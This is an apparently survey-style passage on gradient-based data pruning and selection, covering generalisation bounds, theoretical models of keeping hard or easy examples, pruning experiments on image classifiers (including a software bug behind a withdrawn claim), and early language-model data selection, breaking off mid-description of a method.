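*Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) proves a result that directly involves gradient size. A training method is ε-uniformly stable if replacing any one training example changes the expected loss on any example by at most ε. The expected generalisation gap is then also at most ε.

Their proof compares two SGD runs on datasets that differ in a single example:

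1. With probability 1 − 1/n, a step uses an example that both datasets contain. If the loss is convex and smooth and the step is small enough, the two models move no further apart.
2. With probability 1/n, the step uses the example that differs. The models then move apart by at most 2ηL, where L is an upper limit on the gradient norm.
3. Over a whole run the expected distance is therefore at most 2L/n times the sum of the step sizes. A distance d between the models changes the loss on any example by at most L · d, which brings in a second factor of L.

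The result is

expected gap ≤ (2L²/n) × (sum of the step sizes)

For convex losses, the bound on the generalisation gap after k passes through the data with a constant step size η is 2ηkL², where L is the maximum gradient norm. With η = 0.01, L = 1 and five passes, the gap is at most 0.1, and halving L divides the bound by four. L must bound the gradient norm for every possible example at every parameter setting, so one extreme gradient can make the bound useless. With non-convex losses, including those of neural networks, two models trained on datasets that differ in one example can move further apart even when they update on the examples they share. For this case, Hardt and colleagues require shrinking step sizes and limit the number of steps, which can grow only slightly faster than the number of training examples n.

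Yin and colleagues extend the argument to batches. They find that batch training is as stable as training on one example at a time, up to a batch size that depends on a measure similar to the gradient diversity ratio. More diverse gradients therefore allow larger batches without loss of stability, but the result does not guarantee a smaller generalisation gap than with single-example SGD.

### Information bounds

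Another approach starts from the idea that a model which retains little information about its particular training examples can't do much better on them than on new data. This approach is easiest to apply to stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a version of SGD that adds random noise to each step. The noise hides an example's contribution to the step if that contribution is small.

Earlier bounds used the gradient norm to measure the contribution. Negrea and colleagues (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD via Data-Dependent Estimates*, replace it with gradient incoherence, the difference between one example's gradient and the average gradient of the others. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) notes that incoherence can be much smaller than the norm. It is zero if all the gradients are identical, however large their norm.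 The average squared incoherence over n examples equals the within-group gradient variance times (n/(n − 1))², so incoherence and variance are practically the same measure in a large dataset.

Neu, Dziugaite and colleagues (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, cover ordinary SGD by adding noise only in the analysis. Their bound depends on the gradient variance along the training path, on how quickly gradients change near that path, and on how sensitive the final loss is to small changes in the parameters. In the version that *On the Generalization of Models Trained with SGD* (2021) writes out, the main term is proportional to

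√[(1/n) × Σ (η²/σ²)(V + S)]

where the sum runs over training steps, σ² is the variance of the imaginary noise at each step, and S is the local sensitivity of the gradient. More imaginary noise reduces the weight on V but increases S and the penalty for disturbing the final model. The bound is therefore useful only if the loss is fairly flat around the path. *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (2026) exploits this flatness to tighten such bounds, and also combines it with gradient incoherence.

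The gradient variance is small if the gradients are short, or long but nearly identical, so these bounds favour small, similar gradients. GRACE, the score for sets of training responses, is also based on a generalisation bound.

These results don't give a rule for choosing data. A thousand copies of one example have perfectly coherent gradients but add no new information, and a model with zero gradients everywhere has stopped learning. The theorems assume that the training set is a random sample from the same distribution as the test data. If a researcher keeps only examples with small, aligned gradients, the guarantee applies to new data filtered the same way, not to the original population.

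### From gradient norm to margin

Deciding which examples to keep requires a calculation of the test error after pruning. Exact calculations exist mainly for linear classifiers, which predict the label +1 or −1 from the sign of θ · x, where x is the input. The margin of an example with label y is m = y(θ · x). It is positive when the prediction matches the label, and it grows with distance from the decision boundary, where θ · x = 0. Logistic regression uses the loss log(1 + e^(−m)), so the gradient norm is

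‖g‖ = ‖x‖ / (1 + e^m)

The gradient norm is again the error times the length of the input. For an input of length 1, it is 0.88 at a margin of −2, 0.50 at zero and 0.12 at 2. If all inputs are equally long, keeping the examples with the largest gradients means keeping those with the smallest margins, which are the hard examples. The models below mostly use high-dimensional random Gaussian inputs, whose lengths are nearly equal, so large gradients still correspond closely to small margins.

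However, the link between margin and gradient norm holds only for the signed margin. Some of the papers define difficulty as distance from the boundary and ignore the label. Distance and signed margin agree when the labels are correct and the scoring model is accurate. But a mislabelled example far from the boundary counts as easy by distance, even though its gradient is among the largest in the dataset.

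### Plentiful and scarce data

*Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) analyses P random inputs with N entries each, labelled without error by a "teacher" linear classifier. A second classifier, the probe, scores each example by its margin. A new classifier then trains on the fraction of examples with the smallest margins, and the theory gives its test error when P and N are both large.

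With a perfect probe, keeping the hardest examples is much better than keeping a random subset of the same size when data are plentiful (high P/N). When data are scarce (low P/N), keeping the hardest examples is worse than random, and keeping the easiest is better. Sorscher and colleagues explain that easy examples give coarse information about the boundary, while hard ones give fine detail that is of little use until the model has learned the coarse information. They found the same switch in an image classifier on CIFAR-10, using EL2N as the score.

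If a fixed fraction of the hardest examples is kept, such as 20%, then as the dataset grows, the error at first falls exponentially with the number of examples kept, and later follows the same power law as random pruning. To maintain the exponential rate, the fraction has to shrink as the dataset grows.

Dohmatob (2026), in *Hard Way, The Only Way*, finds the exact optimum for a linear model trained with squared loss, assuming perfect labels and a perfect scorer. When P is much larger than N, the best choice is about 2N examples in a thin band close to the boundary but not touching it. The formulas give these test errors for N = 40 and P = 40,000:

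| Training set | Examples kept | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 40,000 | 0.76% |
| The hardest examples | 80 | 0.027% |
| A thin band just off the boundary | 80 | 0.023% |

Much of this improvement comes from the choice of loss. Squared loss pulls every output towards +1 or −1, so it penalises correct predictions on examples far from the boundary for being too large. Inside a thin band, all the examples are about equally far from the boundary, and a linear model can fit their labels almost exactly. The error falls as √(N/P) with the full dataset and as N/P with pruning. In the model of Sorscher and colleagues, which does not use squared loss, training on all the data already achieves the N/P rate. For regression, Dohmatob finds that using all the data is best when the process that generates the labels matches the truth.

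When the number of examples, P, is much smaller than the number of input entries, N, it is best to keep the easiest 54% of examples. With 100 times as many input entries as examples, this lowers the predicted error only slightly, from 47.5% when training on everything to 47.1%. If the scorer is poor, it is best to keep all the data.

### Imperfect scorers

A perfect scorer already contains the boundary that the new model is supposed to learn. Sorscher and colleagues acknowledge that selection passes on some of the scorer's information about the target, and they also analyse imperfect scorers. If the scorer's boundary is 10° away from the teacher's, keeping less than 24% of a very large dataset brings no further benefit. At 20°, the limit is 46%. These angles correspond to error rates of only 5.6% and 11.1%, so a fairly accurate scorer can still be too inaccurate for aggressive pruning.

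Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon (2023), in *Towards a statistical theory of data selection under weak supervision*, are more optimistic about weak scorers. The labels are unknown at first, so the researcher uses a surrogate model's predictions to choose which examples to label and train on. For logistic regression on features from 34,345 images, a surrogate trained on 1,472 other images selected about as well as one trained on 14,720. Some of the selected subsets gave a lower test error than the full dataset. Information from the surrogate's training data can't fully explain this, because the improvement persisted when the surrogate was trained on far fewer examples than the selection left out.

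They also show that sampling by gradient norm is optimal only among unbiased schemes, which reweight the selected examples to preserve the average loss. When the number of parameters is fixed and the dataset is very large, the best sampling probability for such a scheme is proportional to the root-mean-square gradient norm over the labels the example might have, adjusted for the curvature of the loss and capped at 1. This is close to the importance-sampling rule, but it is chosen to make the final model accurate rather than to reduce the noise in each step.

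Selection without reweighting is biased, but it can outperform unbiased selection by an arbitrarily large factor. The final parameters are more precise when the loss curves more sharply around its minimum, and biased selection can increase the average curvature, which unbiased selection leaves unchanged. In a regression with a single input spread evenly between −1 and 1, inputs near the ends determine the slope best. An unbiased scheme selects them more often but then gives them less weight, which undoes part of the benefit. Keeping only the 10% of examples furthest from zero, at full weight, gives about half the estimation error of the best unbiased scheme.

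These results support preferring hard examples, but not always the very hardest. Kolossov and colleagues find that easy examples are better in some high-dimensional cases. In others, they find that mildly favouring hard examples helps, but taking only the hardest fails badly.

### When pruning changes the answer

Biased selection is safe only if the pruned data lead to the same best parameters as the full data. In the regression example they do, because the true relationship is a straight line and the noise averages to zero at every input. If the relationship is curved, a line fitted to the data at the extreme inputs differs from the best line for all the data.

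*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (Ayed and Hayou, 2023) analyses methods that score each example and keep a fixed fraction with the best scores. As the dataset grows, the kept examples behave like a sample from a different distribution, and training converges to the best parameters for that distribution. If none of these parameters are also best for the original distribution, some error remains however much data is available. Random pruning preserves the original distribution, so with enough data it then reaches a lower error than the score-based method.

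Ayed and Hayou use this to explain why most score-based methods do worse than random pruning when they keep 30% of the data or less. In a logistic regression pruned by GraNd, the kept examples resembled the original data less as the fraction kept shrank, and the test loss stopped improving much with more data. They propose choosing most of the kept examples from those with high scores and the rest, 10% in this example, at random to correct for the shift. They do not claim that this always beats random pruning.

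The theorem is consistent with the results of Sorscher and colleagues. Their teacher classifies every example correctly, so it remains a best solution however the data is pruned. It is rarely possible to check whether the same is true for a real dataset and model.

### Poor labels

Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, add a labeller that makes mistakes. Their model has separate boundaries for the truth, the labeller of the training data and the scorer. They prove that when data are plentiful and the scorer is excellent, it is best to keep the hardest examples if the labeller is also excellent, and the easiest otherwise.

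The reversal happens because the labeller's mistakes are concentrated near the true boundary. A labeller whose boundary is 20° off mislabels 11% of examples overall, but the error rate is about half near the true boundary and only 0.3% at a distance of one standard deviation of the input. With such a labeller, the hardest examples have the least reliable labels. Keeping hard examples therefore requires good labels as well as plentiful data, whereas the earlier theory might suggest that plentiful data are enough. In simulations by Dohmatob and colleagues that varied dataset size and label quality, keeping hard examples beat using all the data only when data were plentiful and labels were good. They also analyse a rule that first discards examples whose labels disagree with the scorer.

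An experiment on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, tested the reversal. A pretrained model both labelled and scored the images. Keeping the easy examples worked better when this model had learned from 160,000 images, and keeping the hard ones worked better when it had learned from all 1.2 million, which agrees with the theory. But because the same model produced the labels and the scores, the experiment does not separate the effect of better labels from that of better scores.

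Their explanation of results on mathematical reasoning is weaker. Training on small sets of difficult problems has improved language models' average scores on a competition test, while scores on its hardest questions kept rising with much larger training sets. Dohmatob and colleagues attribute this to the base model being a strong labeller for most questions and a weak one for the hardest. In those experiments, however, larger models wrote many of the training solutions, and the base model was trained on them. Also, when the labeller is poor, the theorem favours keeping easy examples, which is different from adding more data.

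### What the models leave out

In the linear models the inputs are fixed, so an example's distance from the true boundary never changes. A neural network learns its own features, so an example that is hard at the start may become easy once the network has learned the right feature. The experiment with the frozen layer shows how much feature learning affects gradients. Dohmatob and colleagues list non-linear models as future work.

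Pretraining makes it harder to say when data is plentiful. In the theory, data is plentiful when there are many examples per input dimension, for a model that starts with no knowledge. A pretrained model probably has far fewer directions left to learn than it has parameters, but none of these theories provides an estimate of how many. Counting parameters instead would imply that data is nearly always scarce and easy examples are best, since a large pretrained model may have billions of parameters and a few thousand examples for fine-tuning. However, Sorscher and colleagues found that a pretrained image model could match its full-data accuracy after fine-tuning on only 10% of CIFAR-10.

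Sorscher and colleagues' model and Dohmatob's optimum for plentiful data do not include mislabelled data. The 2025 model does, but only as the mistakes of a labeller with a slightly wrong boundary. Human annotators and automatic collection also produce errors far from any boundary. If 5% of labels are wrong at random, all inputs are equally long, and the scorer knows the true boundary, every mislabelled example has a negative margin and a larger gradient than any correctly labelled one. Keeping the 10% of examples with the largest gradients then makes half the kept labels wrong, while keeping the 10% closest to the boundary leaves the error rate at 5%. A less accurate scorer would give some mislabelled examples smaller gradients, so in this case improving the scorer can make pruning by gradient norm worse.

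## Pruning experiments on image classifiers

The solvable models predict that the value of hard examples depends on how much data there is and how good its labels are. Pruning experiments test this on real networks. Most of those on image classifiers build on the 2021 study in which Paul and colleagues introduced GraNd and EL2N. They issued a corrected version in 2023, after one of the main claims turned out to be the result of a software bug.

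### From gradient norm to error vector

GraNd averages an example's gradient norm over training runs with different starting weights and batch orders. Per-example gradients of a whole network are slow to compute, so Paul and colleagues looked for a faster measure that would rank examples in nearly the same order.

Let p be the vector of predicted probabilities, y the label vector, and ψₖ the gradient of the network's k-th raw output with respect to the parameters. With cross-entropy loss, the per-example gradient is

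g = Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ) ψₖ

and its squared length is

‖g‖² = Σₖ Σₗ (pₖ − yₖ)(pₗ − yₗ) ψₖ · ψₗ

If the output gradients ψₖ are mutually perpendicular, every term with k ≠ l is zero. If they also have the same length c for every class and every example, then ‖g‖ = c‖p − y‖. The constant c doesn't affect the ranking, so examples can be ranked by the length of the error vector p − y, as in EL2N. Katharopoulos and Fleuret had reached the same vector through an upper bound on the gradient norm. In EL2N, its length, up to the constant c, approximates the gradient norm, with an accuracy that depends on the two assumptions.

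Suppose a network splits its probability evenly between "cat" and "dog" for a picture of a cat. The error vector has entries −0.5 and 0.5, so its length is 0.71. If the gradients of the two outputs are perpendicular and each has length c, the gradient norm is 0.71c. But if the network uses much the same features for both animals, so that the cosine between these gradients is 0.5, the gradient norm is only 0.5c. EL2N would then overrate this image relative to one where the network confuses a cat with a lorry.

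The paper bases its orthogonality assumption on an earlier finding that output gradients, averaged over examples, stay nearly perpendicular between classes throughout training. Its own experiments suggest that the approximation becomes accurate after a few epochs (passes through the training data). EL2N was also slightly better than GraNd for pruning, so closely matching the gradient norm can't be the whole reason EL2N works.

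### Half of CIFAR-10

Paul and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, two standard image classifiers, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10, a ten-class set with 180,000 training images. Each accuracy is the average of four networks retrained with different random seeds from the ten scoring networks, which rules out a score that only describes the networks that produced it.

"Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reports that deleting half of CIFAR-10 using EL2N scores from early in training gave slightly better accuracy than training on all of it. On CIFAR-100, EL2N could remove a quarter of the data without loss, while removing the same amount with GraNd lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. EL2N scores computed after 20 epochs were competitive with forgetting scores computed over a full run of 200 epochs. The forgetting score, introduced by Toneva and colleagues (2018), counts how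 often a network misclassifies an image it had previously classified correctly.

Three further checks support their view that EL2N describes the dataset more than the network:

- Scores from a single network pruned less well than averages. Ten to twenty runs were enough, and more made no real difference.
- ResNet-18 scores worked as well for pruning the training data of VGG13, a different type of network, as VGG13's own scores did.
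- Scores averaged over nine networks with different learning rates and weight decays worked as well as scores from nine well-tuned networks.

They also tried three variants that ignore the label, such as the distance between the predicted probabilities and a uniform guess. None did significantly better than random selection, so the useful information is in the error, not just the network's confidence.

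CIFAR-10 has many near-redundant images, so EL2N needs to be compared with random selection. Freese and Theunissen (2026), in *Data Pruning*, repeated the experiment with a VGG-16 network, again scoring with ten networks after 20 epochs. They could remove about 40% of CIFAR-10 with negligible loss of accuracy, but at that level pruning with EL2N gave accuracy only about two points higher than random pruning. On MNIST, where they could remove about 90%, the advantage was even smaller. Removing the supposedly most important images first, instead of last, made little difference at these moderate levels. If that holds generally, much of the success of moderate pruning comes from redundancy in the data, and the score contributes only a little.

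### The highest scores and wrong labels

The highest-scoring images are not always the most useful for training. Paul and colleagues sorted CIFAR-10 by EL2N and trained on a window that always contained 40% of the images. Accuracy rose as they moved the window from the easiest images towards the hardest, but fell again once the window included the very highest scorers. The best window left out about 500 of the highest-scoring images, or 1% of the dataset. Many of the highest-scoring images were blurred, taken from strange angles or set against unusual backgrounds.

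They then picked 10% of the images at random and shuffled their labels. The best window now left out more of the highest-scoring images, because wrongly labelled images tend to have high EL2N scores. An image's score also usually rose after its label changed. When the labels were clean and the window held 50% of the images, leaving out the highest-scoring images no longer helped, so a larger training set seems to tolerate them better.

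One possible explanation comes from how fast the output gradients changed from one epoch to the next, which the team tracked for groups of 100 images with similar scores. They changed faster for images with higher scores, which the team takes as a sign that hard images drive the learning of features. With shuffled labels, the rate of change dropped sharply for images with the very highest scores. The team hypothesizes that the network makes little progress on these images, perhaps because they are unrepresentative or mislabelled.

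Mislabelling 10% of the images only shifted the best window. When Freese and Theunissen mislabelled 30%, the usual rule of deleting low-scoring images first made accuracy collapse, because most of the mislabelled images had high scores and were kept until last. Deleting the *highest*-scoring images first initially raised accuracy, and on MNIST and CIFAR-10 it did almost as well as an ideal procedure that removes all the mislabelled images first. The wrong labels were assigned at random, which probably makes them easier to detect than the mistakes people make between similar classes.

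So the right rule for using the same score can reverse depending on the share of wrong labels, which is usually unknown. Paul and colleagues suggest tuning the two ends of the window on a validation set, which requires some images with trustworthy labels. Tang, Zhang and Wang (2023) found in *Exploring Data Redundancy in Real-world Image Classification through Data Selection* that images with unusually large gradient norms sometimes made models worse. To set an upper limit on the norm, they planted ten wrong labels in CIFAR-10 and lowered the limit until it excluded all ten. They built subsets from images that fell between the lower and upper limits in enough epochs, keeping 18% to 30% of the original data across datasets that included medical images. However, ten labels is a small sample, and random errors in CIFAR-10 may not resemble the labelling errors in endoscopy frames.

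### GraNd at initialisation

The 2021 version of the study also claimed that GraNd could select useful images before any training. Selecting images by their GraNd scores, averaged over random starting weights, reportedly beat random selection significantly and sometimes competed with training on the full dataset. Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, tested this claim on CIFAR-10 with an updated copy of the original code and with a separate, much faster implementation.

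EL2N after 20 epochs remained effective, and GraNd at the same stage performed about as well. GraNd at initialisation did no better than random selection in the updated code and worse than random in the fast implementation.

Kirsch explains what the initial score measures with the simplest possible classifier, which multiplies the input x by a matrix W and converts the result into probabilities p. The gradient with respect to the row of W for class j is (pⱼ − yⱼ)x, so over all rows

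‖g‖ = ‖p − y‖ × ‖x‖

Before training, the classifier has no reason to prefer any class, and each probability is typically close to 1/C, where C is the number of classes. The length of the error vector is then

√[(1 − 1/C)² + (C − 1)/C²] = √[(C − 1)/C]

With ten classes, the error vector's length starts at 0.95 for every image, whatever its label. The score therefore ranks images only by input length, ‖x‖, which is the square root of the sum of their squared pixel values. Computing this length requires no network, and it does not indicate which class an image belongs to. As training proceeds, the error vector's length also begins to differ between images, and the score starts to reflect difficulty.

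On CIFAR-10, Kirsch found a strong rank correlation between initial GraNd and the norm of the input in three implementations. Initial GraNd had little correlation with EL2N, the forgetting score or GraNd from later in training, although those three scores correlated strongly with one another.

The original result came from a bug in Flax, the software library the team used. To score images at initialisation, their code tried to load the saved network from step 0, but Flax treated 0 as if no step had been given and loaded the latest saved network instead. The "untrained" networks had therefore already been trained, which explains why their scores selected images about as well as scores from epoch 20. Flax's developers fixed the bug in April 2021, but Paul and colleagues did not know about it and did not rerun their experiments with a newer version. Their 2023 correction withdraws the claim,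 though its discussion section still contains the words "sometimes even at initialization".

There was also a theoretical reason to doubt scores averaged over initial weights. Those weights contain no information about the labels, so the scores can't depend on the labels either, and the same paper had found that scores that ignore the labels were no better than random.

### Extreme pruning and coverage

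Both scores fail when only a small part of the data is left. Paul and colleagues saw a sharp drop in accuracy and suggested that the hardest images leave out whole groups that are common in the test data. *Coverage-centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) measured this drop with two related difficulty scores. On CIFAR-10, keeping the 70% of images with the highest forgetting scores gave 95.4% accuracy. Keeping the top 10% gave 34.0%, compared with 79.0% for a random 10%. Keeping the hardest 10% by area under the margin (AUM), a score designed to detect wrong labels, gave 28.1%.

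To test the explanation, they measured coverage as the average distance from a test image to the nearest image in the kept subset, using the features of a network trained on all the data. A shorter distance means better coverage.

| Share of CIFAR-10 kept | Random | Highest forgetting scores | Hardest by AUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.496 | 0.492 | 0.496 |
| 50% | 0.509 | 0.511 | 0.518 |
| 30% | 0.532 | 0.551 | 0.558 |
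| 10% | 0.589 | 0.631 | 0.646 |

Easy images tend to lie in dense regions, where each is close to many others. Deleting some of them does little harm, but keeping only the hardest images leaves these regions empty. Covering these regions is a form of spread, though Zheng and colleagues measure it on features rather than gradients. The two are linked in the last layer, where the gradient is the error multiplied by the feature vector.

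Their remedy, coverage-centric selection (CCS), uses an existing difficulty score but no longer takes the top of the ranking:

1. Delete a fixed share of the very hardest images, which are the most likely to be mislabelled.
2. Divide the remaining range of scores into bands of equal width.
3. Give each band an equal share of the places in the subset, and fill them at random from within the band.
4. If a band has too few images, divide its unused places among the other bands.

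Most images are easy and fall into a few crowded bands, so CCS still selects more hard images than random selection would, but it never excludes the easy ones. With 10% of CIFAR-10 it reached 85.7% accuracy, and with 10% of ImageNet it beat random selection by about five points.

Poor coverage is a plausible reason for the collapse, but probably not the only one. With 10% of the images kept, the average distance for the forgetting score is only 7% longer than for random selection, yet accuracy is 45 points lower. CCS both removes the hardest images and spreads its selection over the rest, so its overall accuracy doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from coverage.

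Freese and Theunissen provide separate evidence that very small subsets need a mixture of low- and high-scoring images. Under extreme pruning with clean labels, keeping the lowest-scoring images gave better accuracy than keeping the highest-scoring ones, as the solvable models predict for scarce data, but random selection beat both. An image that is redundant in a set of 45,000 may be essential in a set of 500, and a score computed once on the full dataset doesn't reflect that change.

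### ImageNet and newer scores

CIFAR-10 is small and clean, with equal numbers of images per class. Sorscher and colleagues compared eight published scores on ImageNet, including two versions of EL2N. Most beat random selection, but only a few matched the accuracy of the full dataset with substantially less data, and even those needed about 80% of it. The best was the memorisation score, which measures how much including an image in the training set raises the probability of its correct label. Calculating it takes a very large amount of computation, because it requires training many networks with and without each image.

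A score that uses no labels and takes much less compute did about as well when at least 70–80% of the data was kept. It groups images by the features of a network trained without labels and counts an image as hard if it is far from the centre of its nearest group. All the scores made class sizes more unequal, which lowered accuracy. A class of easy images can nearly disappear from the subset, so the team had to enforce partial class balance in every ImageNet experiment.

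*DeepCore* (Guo et al., 2022) compared many selection methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet using a common code library. Various methods did well in particular settings, but random selection remained a strong baseline.

Variance of gradients, a score that Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker proposed in 2020, is easy to confuse with gradient diversity. As Paul and colleagues describe it, the method computes how sensitive the network's activations are to each pixel at several points in training. The score is the variance of this sensitivity over time, averaged over pixels. The gradients are taken with respect to the image rather than the parameters, and the variance is across checkpoints rather than examples. Images that look more difficult tend to have higher scores, but it is unclear how the score relates to GraNd.

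EL2N and GraNd are still common baselines, for example in *Distill on a Diet* (2026), a study of pruning for training small models on the outputs of larger ones, but newer methods perform better. *Coresets from Trajectories* (Nagaraj, Ravikumar and Roy, 2025) provides the broadest recent ranking. It also proposes the correlation of loss differences (CLD), which measures how closely the changes in an image's loss between consecutive checkpoints correlate with the changes in average loss on held-out images of the same class.

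Under the one-step formula, each change in loss is roughly the dot product of the image's gradient with the parameter movement, so a high CLD suggests that the image's gradient is aligned with the held-out gradient. Correlation does not depend on scale, so the score contains almost no information about gradient norm. CLD in effect measures gradient alignment with little compute, because it needs only loss values. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for ResNet-18 on ImageNet, averaged over five runs. Training on all the data gives 69.9%.

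| Share of ImageNet kept | Random | EL2N | Forgetting score | CCS with AUM | CLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.9 | 15.2 | 12.7 | 14.9 | 15.9 |
| 10% | 51.2 | 45.2 | 53.2 | 52.0 | 53.8 |
| 30% | 60.9 | 53.2 | 60.9 | 61.8 | 62.9 |
| 50% | 64.1 | 59.5 | 63.2 | 64.3 | 65.8 |
| 70% | 68.8 | 64.2 | 67.9 | 68.8 | 68.9 |
| 90% | 69.1 | 68.8 | 70.0 | 70.1 | 70.1 |

When 10% to 90% of the data is kept, EL2N does worse than random selection, by up to almost eight points. The best methods are only one to three points better than random over most of this range. With 10% kept, CCS beats random selection by less than one point, compared with five in the tests by Zheng and colleagues.

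On CIFAR-100 the order is reversed, and EL2N beats random selection by three points with 10% of the data kept (35.8% against 32.8%) and by four with 50% kept (47.2% against 43.2%). EL2N also leads at very small sizes on both datasets, whereas the earlier studies found that it collapsed there. The training schedules may explain some of the disagreement. Nagaraj and colleagues trained for a fixed number of epochs, so a network with a tenth of the data took a tenth of the steps. Paul and colleagues used the same number of steps for every subset size. The networks in the newer study reached 43% on a random half of CIFAR-100, against 71% on the full set, which suggests that they had too few steps. A comparison between undertrained networks may favour different images.

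The type of label can matter more than the choice of images. A soft label gives a probability for every class, usually from a trained network, instead of a single correct class. *Rethinking Coreset Selection* reports that soft labels improved every selection method tested, and that random selection with soft labels matched or outperformed existing methods. A score may therefore lose its advantage when the labels carry more information.

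### Cause, transfer and cost

Retraining on a pruned subset gives stronger evidence than a correlation between a score and accuracy. If the architecture, schedule and subset size stay the same, and the results are averages over several seeds, then any difference in accuracy from a random subset must come from which images the subset contains. But retraining measures the effect of the whole subset. It doesn't show that each high-scoring image is valuable, because an image's contribution depends on what else is in the subset.

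Studies disagree on whether EL2N tracks the effect of single images. Paul and colleagues compared it with the memorisation scores of 1,015 CIFAR-100 images and saw no correlation. Sorscher and colleagues found a rank correlation above 0.7 on ImageNet, and *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) cites a value of 0.78 from 2022. The later figures are probably more reliable, because the CIFAR-100 sample covers only about 2% of that dataset. However, memorisation measures how an image affects the model's prediction for that same image, not how it affects test accuracy.

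Nearly all these networks started from random weights and saw each image a hundred times or more. A pretrained model already has most of the features it needs, so the share of data it can do without may be very different. The ImageNet-pretrained model, for example, needed only a tenth of CIFAR-10 for fine-tuning. Sorscher and colleagues also pruned the pretraining data. A ResNet-50 pretrained on half of ImageNet, chosen by memorisation score, did as well after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 as one pretrained on all of ImageNet. This is encouraging for transfer between image tasks, but the experiment tested memorisation rather than gradient norm, and it gives little evidence about language models.

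A smaller dataset also doesn't guarantee less computation. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, Paul and colleagues trained ten scoring networks for 20 epochs each, which together equaled one full training run of 200 epochs. They kept the number of training steps fixed, so training on half the data took as much computation as training on all of it. Scoring the data and training the first network on the pruned set therefore took twice as much computation as ordinary training. If half the data also meant half the steps, two training runs would save as much computation as the scoring used, but the accuracy results don't cover that case. Paul and colleagues point out that the scores can come from networks already trained during a search for good settings, in which case scoring adds almost no computation.

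A small proxy model can also reduce computation. Nagaraj and colleagues used CLD scores from a ResNet-18 to choose images for larger networks, and lost less than one point compared with using the larger networks' own scores. The figures below are calculated from their compute formulas for training a ResNet-50 once on ImageNet, in units of 10¹⁵ operations.

| Share kept | Scoring | Training | Total | Accuracy |
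|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 625 | 280 | 905 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 625 | 1,400 | 2,025 | 71.2% |
| 80% | 625 | 2,241 | 2,866 | 75.0% |
| 100% | none | 2,801 | 2,801 | 75.8% |

Keeping 80% of the data leaves accuracy nearly intact, but pruning then takes slightly more compute than training on everything. The formulas also assume that a ResNet-50 needs 4.5 times as much compute per image as a ResNet-18, while the usual estimate is a little over twice as much. With the usual estimate, scoring would use about 45% of the compute of a full run, and even keeping half the data would save only about 5%.

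Pruning can still save computation if many later runs use the same subset, or if scoring takes much less compute. *Effective Data Pruning through Score Extrapolation* (2025) scores only part of a dataset and predicts the remaining scores from similar images, with little loss of accuracy when the share deleted is small. Methods such as InfoBatch avoid a separate scoring stage by skipping examples during training.

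## Selection experiments on language models

Language models are usually pretrained on a huge body of text and then fine-tuned on a much smaller dataset. Unlike most of the image networks, they have therefore already learned much that applies to the examples when scoring begins. This affects both when a gradient score becomes reliable and whether the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring examples are worth keeping.

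### GraNd and EL2N on text

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2022) were the first to try GraNd and EL2N on text, in *BERT on a Data Diet*. They fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained model with 110 million parameters, on two classification tasks: sorting news stories by topic (AG's News) and judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither (MNLI). BERT's pretrained weights are the same at the start of every run, so the team computed GraNd only for the new classifier layer, which starts from random weights. They averaged both scores over five runs. For this layer, GraNd differs from EL2N essentially only in that it also depends on the length of the vector BERT uses to represent the text.

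Subsets selected using scores from early in fine-tuning could perform worse than random ones. On MNLI, the 70% of examples with the highest early scores had a very uneven mix of labels, which suggests that the scores mostly reflected an example's label. The scores became usable after about 500 steps on AG's News but took longer on MNLI, and the team settled on computing them after one full epoch for both datasets.

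With these later scores, keeping the highest-scoring examples worked better than random selection on AG's News, even for small subsets. On MNLI it did worse than random selection until the subset held about 60% of the data. Deleting the few per cent of examples with the highest scores helped on both tasks, as it had on CIFAR-10, and on MNLI a remaining subset of 66% of the data gave better accuracy than the full dataset. Some of the deleted examples are plainly mislabelled, such as a story about the rapper Snoop Dogg joining a college football practice, which was labelled "business".

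Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *When Less is More*, applied EL2N to pretraining data. They scored each passage in 7.6 billion tokens of filtered web text by EL2N, averaged over its tokens, and by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. They trained new models of 124 million parameters on the lowest-, middle- or highest-scoring part of the data, keeping 10% to 70% of it. The middle part worked best for both scores. On held-out web text, the best EL2N subsets did about as well as random ones. Training on the middle half by perplexity gave a model 1% better than training on all the data, and 1.3% better than training on the best EL2N subset of the same size.

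The two scores came from very different models, though the paper presents the result as a win for the simpler score, perplexity. A fully trained 52-billion-parameter model computed the perplexities, while partly trained 124-million-parameter models computed EL2N. Replacing the large model with a small one made perplexity selection 2.2% worse, which is more than its lead over EL2N. The experiment shows that a better scoring model helps, but it doesn't show which score is better when the same model computes both.

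Marion's team also fine-tuned the pretrained models on six language-understanding tasks. In their results table, an EL2N subset has the highest average accuracy on all six, although according to the text, other scores did best on four of them. But the results were erratic. On one task, accuracy fell from 68.6% with 30% of the pretraining data kept to 62.4% with 50%.

Later gradient-based work has focused on fine-tuning, where datasets are small enough to compute a gradient for every example. Here too, selecting the examples with the highest scores works poorly. Marion and colleagues found that the easiest passages were the worst for pretraining, but some fine-tuning experiments got good results from examples with small gradients.

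### GradFiltering and falling gradients

Instruction tuning is fine-tuning a model on pairs of requests and good responses so that it learns to do what users ask. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, select these pairs with a method called GradFiltering, which is based on how much an example's gradient norm falls during training rather than how large it is. A large gradient that shrinks suggests that the model has learned from the example, while one that stays large may mean that the example is confusing or faulty.

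The method uses GPT-2 as a proxy model and works as follows:

1. Freeze GPT-2 and attach five separate sets of LoRA adapters, which are small trainable matrices. Train all five on the whole dataset for two epochs, from different random starting points.
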